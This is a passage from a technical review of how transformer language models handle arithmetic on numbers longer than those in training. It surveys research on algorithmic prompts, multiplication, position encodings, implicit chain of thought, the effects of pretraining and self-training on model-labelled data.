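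Because the weights never change, the ablations isolate the effect of the prompt unusually well:

- Leaving out the equation that gives the carry lowered accuracy considerably, and so did making the model pick out a digit by its position instead of taking the last one.
- Adding detail to the plain scratchpad turned an almost useless prompt into one that generalized to some extent.
- Removing most of the English explanation caused a small drop. Replacing the keywords "Len" and "Max" with "Str" and "Min", which mean something else in code, caused a large one.
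- On a mixture of addition and subtraction, filling the prompt with ordinary examples until it was as long as the algorithmic one brought no improvement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues also tested whether Codex was following the procedure in the worked examples. When they put a wrong digit into every calculation in the examples, accuracy fell to almost zero. When only a few calculations were wrong, it fell slightly. A model that used the examples only as a cue to add in its usual way should have been unaffected by the errors. Whenever Codex got the final answer right, all its intermediate steps were right too.

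Their breakdown of the mistakes is the best evidence on what goes wrong when a pretrained model adds with a scratchpad. Codex never got the sum of a column wrong. More than half of its wrong answers contained an error in copying the remaining digits of the second number. Others contained errors in counting the digits or separating them into a list. Most mistakes came in the early steps, when the lists to be copied were longest, rather than in the late steps beyond the number shown in the examples. Codex could continue the procedure for more steps than it had seen, but it had trouble with long strings of digits, and a scratchpad contains more of these than the original problem does.

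Zhou, Nova and colleagues also inserted the addition procedure into worked examples of word problems, but the model got worse at reasoning about the problems when it used the procedure. They then had one copy of the model reason about each problem and pass the sums to a second copy with the addition prompt. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of correct sums rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the first copy still set up only 57.7% of problems correctly, compared with 70.6% without the procedure.

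### Models that write their own steps

The experiments with LaMDA and Codex are now dated. Researchers no longer need to supply the working by hand, because reasoning models learn in training to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. If a lack of room for intermediate steps were the only obstacle to long addition, these models should have overcome it.

Results from Raju and Netrapalli and from Altabaa and colleagues suggest that reasoning models had not solved length generalization by 2025. Reasoning models still became less accurate as sums got longer, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had an explicit algorithm to follow, much as in an algorithmic prompt.

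A model that plans its own scratchpad has to choose a format, which earlier researchers did for their models. It can copy the remaining digits at every step, which makes the next pair easy to find but takes more than 15,000 symbols for a hundred-digit sum. Or it can write only the digit and carry for each column, which takes a few hundred symbols, and return to the original numbers for every pair. It then has to find, for example, the 63rd digit of each number. This kind of lookup lowered Codex's accuracy, and GPT-4o usually gets it wrong when asked for a single digit of a long number. Where a model's chain of thought is visible, as DeepSeek R1's is, researchers could classify its errors as Zhou, Nova and colleagues did and see which format causes more of them.

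### Steps, detail or unchanged weights?

Prompting succeeded where fine-tuning failed, at least in the work of 2022. Codex extended a procedure from 5 digits to 19, although its pretraining data very likely contained longer numbers and certainly contained much longer strings to copy. A fine-tuned model also has this background, but its training pushes it towards methods that need only work on short problems. With ordinary examples in its prompt, Codex could not reliably add 19-digit numbers in one step, so the prompt that taught the procedure gave it an ability it lacked.

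Written steps can't fully explain the prompted results, though they seem necessary for them. Models fine-tuned on scratchpads also wrote out steps but failed on longer problems, and a plain scratchpad was nearly useless as a prompt for Codex.

The evidence that the detail of the steps matters is much better, because Zhou, Nova and colleagues varied the detail and kept the model the same. One useful detail is an explicit rule for the carry, which removes ambiguity. This matters most when the model sees three examples and should matter little when it sees 100,000. Arranging the steps so that the model never has to search for a digit helps it generalize to longer numbers, and this also helps trained models. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues combined this arrangement with an encoding that made copying reliable, and got from 50 digits to 100.

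Their result is also evidence that a model's weights don't have to stay fixed for it to generalize, since their model was trained from scratch. The LaMDA models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on coin problems, with solved examples placed before each problem, also generalized. Changing the weights does harm when the training problems are all short and allow a shortcut. For example, the T5 model of Qian and colleagues learned to stop adding at the label F. A prompt can't do this harm because it can't overwrite what the model has already learned about continuing a pattern.

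Prompting most likely worked because the model had already learned to copy and repeat in pretraining, and the detailed instructions made the task depend on little else. No experiment described here tests this directly. A direct test would use one pretrained model and one set of detailed solutions with answers of up to five digits. Researchers would put three of the solutions in a prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on thousands of them, and fine-tune another copy with solved examples in front of each problem. They would then test all three on the same 19-digit sums.

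## Multiplication

Each digit of a sum depends on one pair of digits and a carry of 0 or 1, while a digit in the middle of a product depends on several pairs. In 358 × 467 = 167186, three pairs contribute to the hundreds digit of the product: units times hundreds, tens times tens, and hundreds times units.

8 × 4 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 7 = 83

The tens column passes on a carry of 8, which makes 91, so we write 1 and carry 9. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits and so on, the total for column k is

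ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summing over all i + j = k

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the digits before it form the next carry, rₖ.

Adding two 20-digit numbers still involves only one pair of digits per column, but multiplying them takes 400 single-digit multiplications, with up to 20 in one column and carries as large as 179. Longer multiplication problems therefore make it harder both to find the right digits and to do the arithmetic in each column.

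### Relative positions and a few long examples

Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, compared addition and multiplication in models trained from scratch. The models are encoders, which read the whole problem and output every digit of the answer at once. After training on sums of up to five digits, the best models with relative positional encodings got 98.3% of 15-digit sums and 21.3% of 20-digit sums right. Models with absolute positional encodings got at most 3.1% of six-digit sums right.

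On multiplication, models with relative position encodings failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues limited the second number to three digits and lengthened only the first. Accuracy was about 99% or higher when the first number had five digits and zero when it had six. When the second number had one or two digits, the best models' accuracy was 12% and 17%, respectively, with a six-digit first number, and zero with a seven-digit one.

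Carries are a more likely cause of this failure than the growing number of digit pairs, which can't explain it because a three-digit multiplier never puts more than three pairs in a column. In addition, the incoming carry affects the outgoing one in only one column out of ten. In multiplication by 7, the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 6, and it can change the outgoing carry for six of the ten possible digits. A digit of a product therefore tends to depend on a longer run of digits to its right than a digit of a sum does.

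The models could handle long numbers when the answer depended on the same few digits at every length. Jelassi and colleagues asked for just the last two digits of a product, which depend only on the last two digits of each number. With one relative position encoding, the model was perfect up to 35 digits, and even with absolute position encodings it scored 88%.

Retraining a model on long examples alone taught it to compute full 35-digit by 3-digit products, but this took about 1,000 examples, and the model forgot how to multiply five-digit numbers. Train-set priming instead mixes a few long examples into the original training data. With 50 long examples in a set of 5,000, the model got close to 100% right at both lengths. With fewer than 25, it failed on the long products.

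Strictly speaking, priming isn't length generalization, because the training data include problems as long as those in the test. A model primed with 35-digit numbers learned no other new length, and a model primed only with even lengths failed at odd ones. But priming with 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35 digits gave more than 95% accuracy at every length.

The model also practices on more than 50 long products. In all their training procedures, Jelassi and colleagues took the first number from a fixed list and drew a new second number each time. The 50 examples therefore seem to be 50 long numbers, each multiplied by many different three-digit numbers. By the time the model had learned to multiply the long numbers, it had made 1,500 passes through the data and worked on 75,000 long products.

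Priming can still teach a model a new length with few long examples. Jelassi and colleagues say that 500 long examples alone would be far too few, so the model must be reusing much of what it learned from short products. This is useful when a few long problems with known answers are available. Priming also makes pretrained models harder to judge, because a few long products in a large corpus of short ones might prime a model without anyone knowing.

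Position coupling, which gives matching digits the same position number, does extend multiplication beyond the training lengths. Cho and colleagues report that models trained on first numbers of up to 40 digits, with a two-digit multiplier, could handle first numbers of 100 digits or more. To let both numbers grow, they added a scratchpad with two stages. For 37 × 925, the model writes

37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243

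To multiply 37 by 925, the first stage multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting from the units, and writes the results (185, 74 and 333) with their digits reversed. The second stage shifts these results into place and adds them one at a time, giving running totals of 185, 925 and 34225. Each token has three position numbers, which match it to a digit of the first operand, a digit of the second operand and a place value in the final total.

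Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply with a scratchpad, using numbers of up to 10 digits. The models had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on products of up to 20 by 15 digits. Models that used the same scratchpad with NoPE or FIRE generalized only to about 12 by 12 digits. Without the scratchpad, no model mastered the full range of training lengths. Cho and colleagues describe their result as the first length generalization in both operands at once.

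### Layout or training?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems to require links between distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a line. Wei instead arranges two binary numbers along the sides of a grid, where each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the cell contents move diagonally towards the first column, where products with the same place value collect in the same cell. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes a carry to its neighbour.

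Every step involves only adjacent cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Wei then applied the network repeatedly to longer numbers, and it got every test problem right up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,233 decimal digits.

The setup makes this remarkable length generalization much easier to achieve. The grid already contains every product of two digits, so the network never has to find a pair or multiply it. Training supplies the correct next grid for each step, and rounding after every step removes small errors. The network still has to learn how to move and carry the numbers in a way that works at every length.

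The grid layout alone did not make transformers generalize. Wei trained five other networks on the same grids, including transformers with and without RoPE. All of them learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes the failure to attention spreading its weight over the whole grid, so that the weights change with the grid's size. Restricting attention to nearby cells might avoid this.

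The number of steps also grows with the length of the numbers. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out this procedure for arbitrarily long numbers if it answers directly. It would have to write out the steps, as Cho and colleagues' models do.

Bai and colleagues attribute transformers' difficulty with multiplication to the training process. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on products of two four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model learned the units, tens and leading digit first, then the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit.

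The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with written steps that they gradually removed. The network therefore had the capacity to multiply, but ordinary training had failed to find a solution. In the successful model, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer.

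Bai and colleagues then found a way to train the network without written steps. They added an output that had to predict each column's total, ĉₖ, and trained the model to minimize

L = L(answer) + λ L(totals)

where each L on the right measures prediction error and λ sets the importance of the totals. For 358 × 467, the first five totals are 56, 88, 91, 47 and 16. Accuracy rose to 99%, even though the model still wrote only the answer.

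This is good evidence that the training method was at fault in this network, but it comes from one fixed length, so it doesn't show how any of the models would handle longer numbers. Ordinary training also doesn't always get stuck. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) cites 95% accuracy on products of the same size for MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that answered directly. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes to the training.

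### GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023

Early tests suggested that pretrained models could not reliably multiply even short numbers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero on larger products.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It did well on new problems of the sizes it was trained on and much worse on other sizes. When fine-tuned on full written solutions, it was nearly perfect at the trained sizes and failed completely beyond them. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for direct answers and $40,000 for written solutions, didn't help.

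Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method. As evidence, they showed that the partial calculations behind correct answers were more common in the training data than those behind wrong ones. In one test on a problem size new to the model, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps that contained at least one error.

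They also argued that independent errors must accumulate as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of 0.1% per single-digit product, for example, a model would get all nine products right in a three-digit problem 99% of the time, but all 400 in a 20-digit problem only 67% of the time. Accuracy would fall this way even if the model had learned a general method, so the decline alone isn't evidence of pattern matching. The calculation also assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake.

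The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on short products taught GPT-3 a method that failed on longer ones, much as Anil and colleagues had found on other tasks. They are weaker evidence for the suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited, because Cho and colleagues' transformers generalized to products with about twice as many digits as those in training when given suitable intermediate steps and token positions.

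### Accuracy without tools since 2025

Newer language models multiply long numbers much better when they reason before answering. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. The score was roughly the share of significant digits that were right before the first error. No model scored above 60% on multiplication without reasoning, and scores improved only when models could write out long chains of reasoning. Models did very well on addition with or without reasoning.

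Reasoning takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out hidden tool use by commercial models, so they treat the scores as upper bounds. The models include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and their successors may do better.

Reasoning models don't always multiply accurately. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on ten five-digit by five-digit multiplication problems, running each problem three times. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all 30 answers right, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got only 4. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, got 28. The test is too small to establish how these models compare in general.

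*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that reasoning models solved every addition problem in base 10 and did worst on multiplication in base 7. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model failed on 6% of three-digit problems in base 7 and 74% of four-digit ones. Long multiplication works the same way in both bases, but base 7 has a different times table. The result suggests that these models depend partly on familiar base-10 facts, although mistakes in converting between bases could also contribute to the failures.

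Small models that answer directly struggle with much shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Nearly half of the problems were two digits by two digits, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on short problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even as they should be |
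|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B fell from 66.6% on products of up to two by two digits to 26.5% on three by three.

The last column shows an error pattern that differs from those in addition. If a model answers 167146 for 358 × 467, the tens digit is 4 instead of 8, which is wrong but has the correct parity. Random wrong digits would have the correct parity about 44% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had it far more often, while Gemma's and Llama's were at chance, so this isn't a general feature of language models. In the two highest digit columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, similar to the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in addition.

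*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found signs that larger models rely less on memory. In small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on a product was closely related to how often that product appeared in C4, a large collection of web text. Larger models' answers were more often off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, which the paper interprets as a sign of something like long multiplication. But such an error shows only that the units digit is right and the answer is close. The units digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and Dziri and colleagues found that models learn it as a shortcut, so the evidence for a general procedure is weak.

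### Training a model to leave out its steps

Deng and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of written steps with the speed of a direct answer, using a method called implicit chain of thought. They first fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 Small to write out long multiplication with reversed digits. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 and 360, written as 84 + 063. They then trained the model further while removing the steps one token at a time from the left, until it wrote only the answer. An earlier version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to imitate the internal activity of another model that wrote out its steps. It raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 2% to 96%.

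The table gives accuracy when both numbers have the same length:

| Model and method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted to write steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted for the answer | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

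At nine digits, the model was 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its steps. At 11 digits, it still had to write some of the steps, but few enough to run four times as fast with more than 70% accuracy.

The method teaches a model to multiply numbers of the lengths in its training data. Deng and colleagues used separate training data for each length and didn't test the models on longer numbers, so the 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers isn't length generalization. Pretraining doesn't seem essential, since Bai and colleagues got 100% accuracy on four-digit numbers when they used the same method to train a much smaller model from scratch.

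### Which remedies reached multiplication after pretraining

Researchers have tried only some of the remedies for addition on products in a pretrained model:

| Remedy | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit counts | Llama 2, three-digit products (Schwartz and colleagues) | 34.2% to 35.3%, or 24.7% to 31.0% with decimals |
| Fine-tuning on written steps | GPT-3 (Dziri and colleagues) | Near perfect at trained sizes, failed beyond them |
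| Fine-tuning to follow code or pseudocode | Llama-3.1-8B, three-digit fractions (Yang and colleagues) | 20% to 88% |
| Reversed digits, steps gradually removed | GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | 95% to 100% at trained lengths |

Of these, only the GPT-3 experiment clearly tested multiplication problems larger than those in training. Algorithmic prompts extended addition to 19 digits in Codex, but they reached only about 7 digits in multiplication, according to Jelassi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also changed Llama's positional encoding, tokens and digit order while fine-tuning it on a mix of tasks that included multiplication, but those changes had already damaged its addition.

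No experiment described so far tested multiplication in a pretrained model with index hints, FIRE, Abacus, position coupling, right-to-left digit grouping, priming or the number vectors that Barman and colleagues added to language models. Jelassi and colleagues list the use of priming in pretrained language models as an open question.

Some of these remedies would probably help less with products than with sums. Index hints and Abacus only match digits of equal place value, which isn't enough for a product, as the rules of RASP-L suggested. The number vectors have a similar limitation. For a sum x + y, each wave of period T in these vectors follows directly from the matching waves of x and y:

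e^(2πi(x + y)/T) = e^(2πix/T) × e^(2πiy/T)

Kreitner and colleagues show that products have no such simple rule. If each wave has limited precision, a model needs information from several waves of both numbers to calculate one wave of the product.

Cho and colleagues' two-stage scratchpad is a better candidate, because its three position numbers mark the digit pairs needed to compute a product. A pretrained model would have to learn both the written procedure and the new position numbers, and no one has yet reported testing a pretrained model with both.

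## What pretraining contributes to extrapolation

The experiments with Llama 3.1 suggest that pretraining can interfere with a remedy, but it could also help a model extrapolate. A pretrained language model has already learned to copy text and look things up, and it has trained on many long numbers. If it can reuse any of this, it should need less help with long sums than a model trained from scratch.

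The ideal test would train two copies of one network on the same short sums, one starting from pretrained weights and one from random weights, then compare them on longer sums. The available experiments do only parts of this. Some vary the amount of pretraining, while others compare random and pretrained weights but don't test longer numbers.

### Borrowing length from a related task

A model can sometimes handle longer problems in one task because it was trained on a similar task at that length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small six-layer models with RoPE from scratch on several tasks at once. The main task was addition with the digits of every number reversed, on numbers of up to 16 digits, while the related tasks used numbers of up to 32 digits.

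One pair of related tasks splits addition into two parts. In the first, the model adds each column and ignores the carries. In the second, it writes a 1 for every column that receives a carry and a 0 for every other column. For 358 + 467, which the model receives as 853+764, the answers are:

| Task | Answer, units first |
|---|---|
| Sums without carries | 5170 |
| Carry positions only | 0110 |
| Full addition | 5280 |

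Adding the first two answers column by column, and writing 0 if a column reaches 10, gives the third. A model that can do both tasks at 32 digits has therefore practised every part of a 32-digit sum except combining them. In other experiments, the related task was either reversed subtraction of up to 32 digits or multiplication of a number of up to 16 digits by a three-digit number, with written steps. When the related task was multiplication, addition was limited to 8 digits.

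Models trained on addition alone failed beyond their training length. Models also trained on any of these related tasks could often add numbers up to the related task's length limit. However, results varied noticeably between five runs on the same data, depending on the starting weights. In the experiment with the two carry tasks, accuracy during training was stable for sums of up to 16 digits, rose and fell for 17 to 32 digits, and remained low beyond 32 digits.

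Cai and colleagues trained models on long examples of a control task that had the same format as addition but only required copying the first number. This didn't help with long sums, so long inputs alone don't explain the gain. Copying doesn't require lining up two numbers, so alignment may be part of what the related tasks taught. It can't be the whole explanation, because the task of adding without carries helped more than the carry-position task, although both require aligned digits. The two tasks together helped most.

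The training lengths also had to be similar. Cai and colleagues varied both length limits between 4 and 256 digits and measured the average difference in accuracy between addition and the related tasks. This difference was smallest when the two limits were within a factor of two. They suggest that when the limits are further apart, the model learns the difference in length as if it were part of the tasks. The measure is imperfect because the difference is also small when both tasks have the same limit and there is nothing to transfer. In these experiments, related tasks could be about twice as long as the main task before the benefit faded.

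Cai and colleagues found that removing RoPE weakened the transfer in most of their experiments, although NoPE often extrapolates better than RoPE when a model learns a single task. RoPE may therefore be less of a handicap in a model that has learned many tasks, as language models have. Cai and colleagues also replaced the output of each attention head with its average, one head at a time, to see which heads each task needed. When addition extrapolated well, it and the related task tended to depend on similar heads, but there was no such link with the copying control. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the model were reusing one method for both tasks.

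### More pretraining, longer sums

Pretraining might work in the same way, as a very large collection of related tasks. Cai and colleagues tested this with SmolLM-360M, a language model with 360 million weights that Hugging Face pretrained on text and code. Hugging Face published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different stages of pretraining, and Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from step 160,000 to step 2.56 million on reversed addition. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero when prompted to do the task.

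Cai and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from later pretraining checkpoints did steadily better on sums longer than those in their fine-tuning data. They show this trend in a graph but give no numbers for it in the text. They found the same trend when models had to find the shortest path through a maze.

Cai and colleagues' comparison of SmolLM checkpoints is the most direct evidence that pretraining helps with longer sums, because the checkpoints share one architecture and differ only in how much pretraining they had. But the earliest checkpoint already had 160,000 steps, and the paper doesn't describe a SmolLM trained from random weights. The experiment therefore shows that more pretraining helps, but not how much better a pretrained model is than one with none. The paper's six-layer models can't stand in for a SmolLM without pretraining, because they were much smaller and processed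 about 20 million examples in training, compared with 320,000 for SmolLM.

SmolLM also benefited from related tasks during fine-tuning, and again the copying control didn't help it add longer numbers. But it was already good at copying strings longer than those in its fine-tuning data. This fits the finding by Veitsman and colleagues that fine-tuning a GPT-2 model to copy strengthened attention heads it already had.

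### Language, numbers or easier training?

Cai and colleagues conclude that pretraining on natural language gives a model methods it can reuse on unfamiliar tasks, but there are at least two other explanations.

The first possible explanation is exposure to numbers. Before fine-tuning, SmolLM couldn't add reversed numbers when prompted, but the test didn't rule out that it could add ordinary ones. Later checkpoints had trained on more text and code, presumably including more sums and long numbers. In the experiments with small models, training on 32-digit subtraction was enough to extend addition to that length, so ordinary sums in the corpus could have had a similar effect. The maze results suggest that exposure to numbers isn't the whole explanation, because every location in the maze had a token that was new to the model, and training on arithmetic wouldn't obviously help it find a path.

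The second explanation is that later checkpoints are easier to train. Each model had only 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, and one that has barely learned 16-digit sums will probably fail at 17 digits. Fine-tuning every checkpoint to the same accuracy at the trained lengths would show whether the later ones still extrapolated further.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) pretrained a network of GPT-2's size (124 million weights) on web text after filtering out mathematical symbols and most numerals. They then trained it, and a second network with the same architecture but random starting weights, on 10,000 short problems such as 3+4-2=5. The training problems never used zero as a number, although it could appear as the last digit of an answer such as 10. The test problems all included zero as an operand or as the answer.

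Neither network could solve problems containing zero when zero was absent from the training data. Adding a few examples of zero improved both, but the pretrained network needed about half as many (48.5% fewer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 56%). With 64 such examples, it got more than 60% of the test problems right.

The saving is good evidence that pretraining can speed up the learning of arithmetic even when the corpus contains almost no written sums. It doesn't fully separate language from knowledge of numbers, because Zeng and colleagues converted most numerals into words such as "fifty" and left common dates and times in the text. The test also involves a missing digit instead of longer numbers. For extrapolation, the failure without examples is discouraging. Two larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, failed in the same way, although their pretraining data included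 mathematics. (Zeng and colleagues gave them new tokens for the digits and symbols, so they couldn't use what they had learned about the old ones.)

Pretraining can also help without any language. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained very small transformers on abstract sequences generated by simple rules, and then on arithmetic. The table shows the average share of correct digits, with the same arithmetic data for every starting point:

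| First stage of training | Addition, 5 digits | Reversed addition, 10 digits | Multiplication, 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 59.1% | 76.4% | 42.7% |
| Nested brackets of 16 kinds | 87.8% | 83.5% | 39.4% |
| Rows of bits that change by a fixed rule | 69.6% | 91.1% | – |
| Merging two lists without duplicates | 48.6% | 50.8% | 63.5% |
| Copying | 54.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |

The best first stage differed by task, and some made the model worse. Practice at copying lowered accuracy on reversed addition by 34 points, even though copying seems useful for long sums. On ordinary addition, Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.7% to 69.7% by keeping only the attention layers from the copying stage and resetting the other weights. A pretrained network can therefore contain both something that helps with arithmetic and something that interferes with it.

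Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the first stage helped merely by giving the weights a better range of sizes. They shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes but destroys the arrangement. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 87.8% to 61.0%, almost the same as with random weights, so most of that gain came from learned structure. The results for reversed addition are less clear because they varied widely between runs, and shuffling lowered accuracy only from 90.1% to 82.9%, still above the 76.4% for random weights. Easier training could plausibly explain part of that gain.

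In an earlier paper from the same group, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned multiplication better after training on well-chosen abstract sequences than after pretraining on web text. Any benefit SmolLM got from its corpus therefore need not have come from the meaning of the text. Repeated patterns, lists and matching brackets, all common in code, may have been enough. But Shinnick and colleagues tested numbers of the same length as those in training, so their results show only that such data can make arithmetic easier to learn.

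A model that learns faster doesn't necessarily learn a different method. *Shattered Compositionality* reports fine-tuning Pythia-1B on sums of four numbers, a task the model couldn't do at all beforehand. It learned the leading digits first, as models trained from scratch did. We would expect the opposite order if pretraining had given it the school method of working from the units column, although the model also had to write its answers with the leading digit first.

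### Models that label their own training data

A model that can go even slightly beyond its training length can use that ability to train itself. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with models trained on short problems with correct answers. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Generate new problems slightly longer than those in the last round.
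2. Have the current model answer them.
3. Discard answers that look unreliable, if the task requires it.
4. Train the model on the remaining answers together with all the earlier data, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.

In symbols, the new training set in round r is

Dᵣ = {(xᵢ, Mᵣ₋₁(xᵢ))}

where each xᵢ is a problem and Mᵣ₋₁(xᵢ) is the answer from the previous round's model. For addition, each round usually added one digit and 50,000 new problems. The main models had 14 million weights and no positional encoding.

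| Task | Longest problems with correct answers supplied | Filter | Longest problems solved reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | Length and voting | 10 by 10 digits |

Both filters work without the correct answers. The length filter removes answers that are too short, because the model often drops digits or leaves out steps on unfamiliar long problems. For multiplication, it removed any answer more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest one in the same batch. The voting filter used five models trained from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models' average accuracy was 31%, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Without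 filters, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

Whether this counts as length generalization depends on what we mean by training data. By the time a model can add 100-digit numbers, it has trained on problems almost that long. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues compare the method to automated train-set priming, in which the model provides the long examples itself. But people supplied correct answers only for problems of up to 16 digits, and this is the limit that matters when long problems are easy to generate and hard to solve.

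The method still needs a model that gets some slightly longer problems right. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues say that models multiplying directly, with no written steps, don't meet this condition. When a model does, the distance it can extrapolate grows from round to round, so later rounds can add several lengths at once. This faster schedule reached 10-digit by 10-digit products in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, it used the models' true accuracy on longer problems to decide which lengths to add, so unlike the basic method, it needs correct answers to those problems.

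### How errors build up

Mistakes in one round become training data for the next. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, accuracy would fall to 43% of its starting value over the 84 rounds needed to go from 16 to 100 digits. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues saw this kind of decline, which they call an error avalanche, in the failed runs. On ordinary addition without a filter, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed.

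Most wrong digits in reversed addition were off by one, and most missing digits were near the end of the answer, where the leading digits are. To see how many errors a model could tolerate, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues put artificial mistakes into its training data and continued training for five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Mistakes that resembled the model's own, such as missing digits, did more harm than random answers of the right length. In one test, models remained robust when up to 80% of the newest answers were random. Random answers probably do less harm because they have no pattern for the model to learn, whereas dropping the last digit is a simple rule.

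With further training, models became less accurate on the 19-digit problems they had earlier answered wrongly, because they had memorized the wrong answers. They could still go on to longer sums if such errors were rare enough. Models that scored below 98% on 11-digit sums got worse as they trained on more of their own 11-digit answers.

Random training sums almost never contain long carries, so a model that had learned a shortcut might fail on them. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues took models that had trained on their own answers up to 19 digits and tested them on sums with carries through as many as 20 columns. Accuracy fell to 80% on the longest carries when the numbers were written in the usual order. It stayed close to 100% when they were reversed, so the models trained on reversed numbers had learned much more than how to add typical random numbers.

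### Self-training from pretrained weights

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried the method on pretrained Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They used reversed addition, gave every digit its own token and trained low-rank corrections to the weights. The larger model extrapolated further in each round. With the faster schedule, both reached long sums in fewer rounds than the 14-million-weight model trained from scratch. They also needed to process only about 150,000 examples in the first stage, compared with about 10 million for the from-scratch model.

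Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues credit pretraining for the faster progress, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The Llama models are at least 70 times larger than the small model, and they use RoPE, while the small model has no positional encoding. A large network might extrapolate better even when trained from scratch. However, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models trained from scratch on 40-digit sums were no better at longer sums and sometimes worse. Size alone is therefore an uncertain explanation. The Llama models also needed little data, which fits with the reduction in data that Zeng and colleagues measured in a controlled comparison.

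The result also suggests that, in the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B did badly with single-digit tokens and reversed numbers because it had too little practice with them. The smaller Llama models used the same two changes and the same kind of low-rank training, but they trained on reversed addition for all 1,200 steps of their first stage and learned it well enough to add numbers longer than those in their training data.
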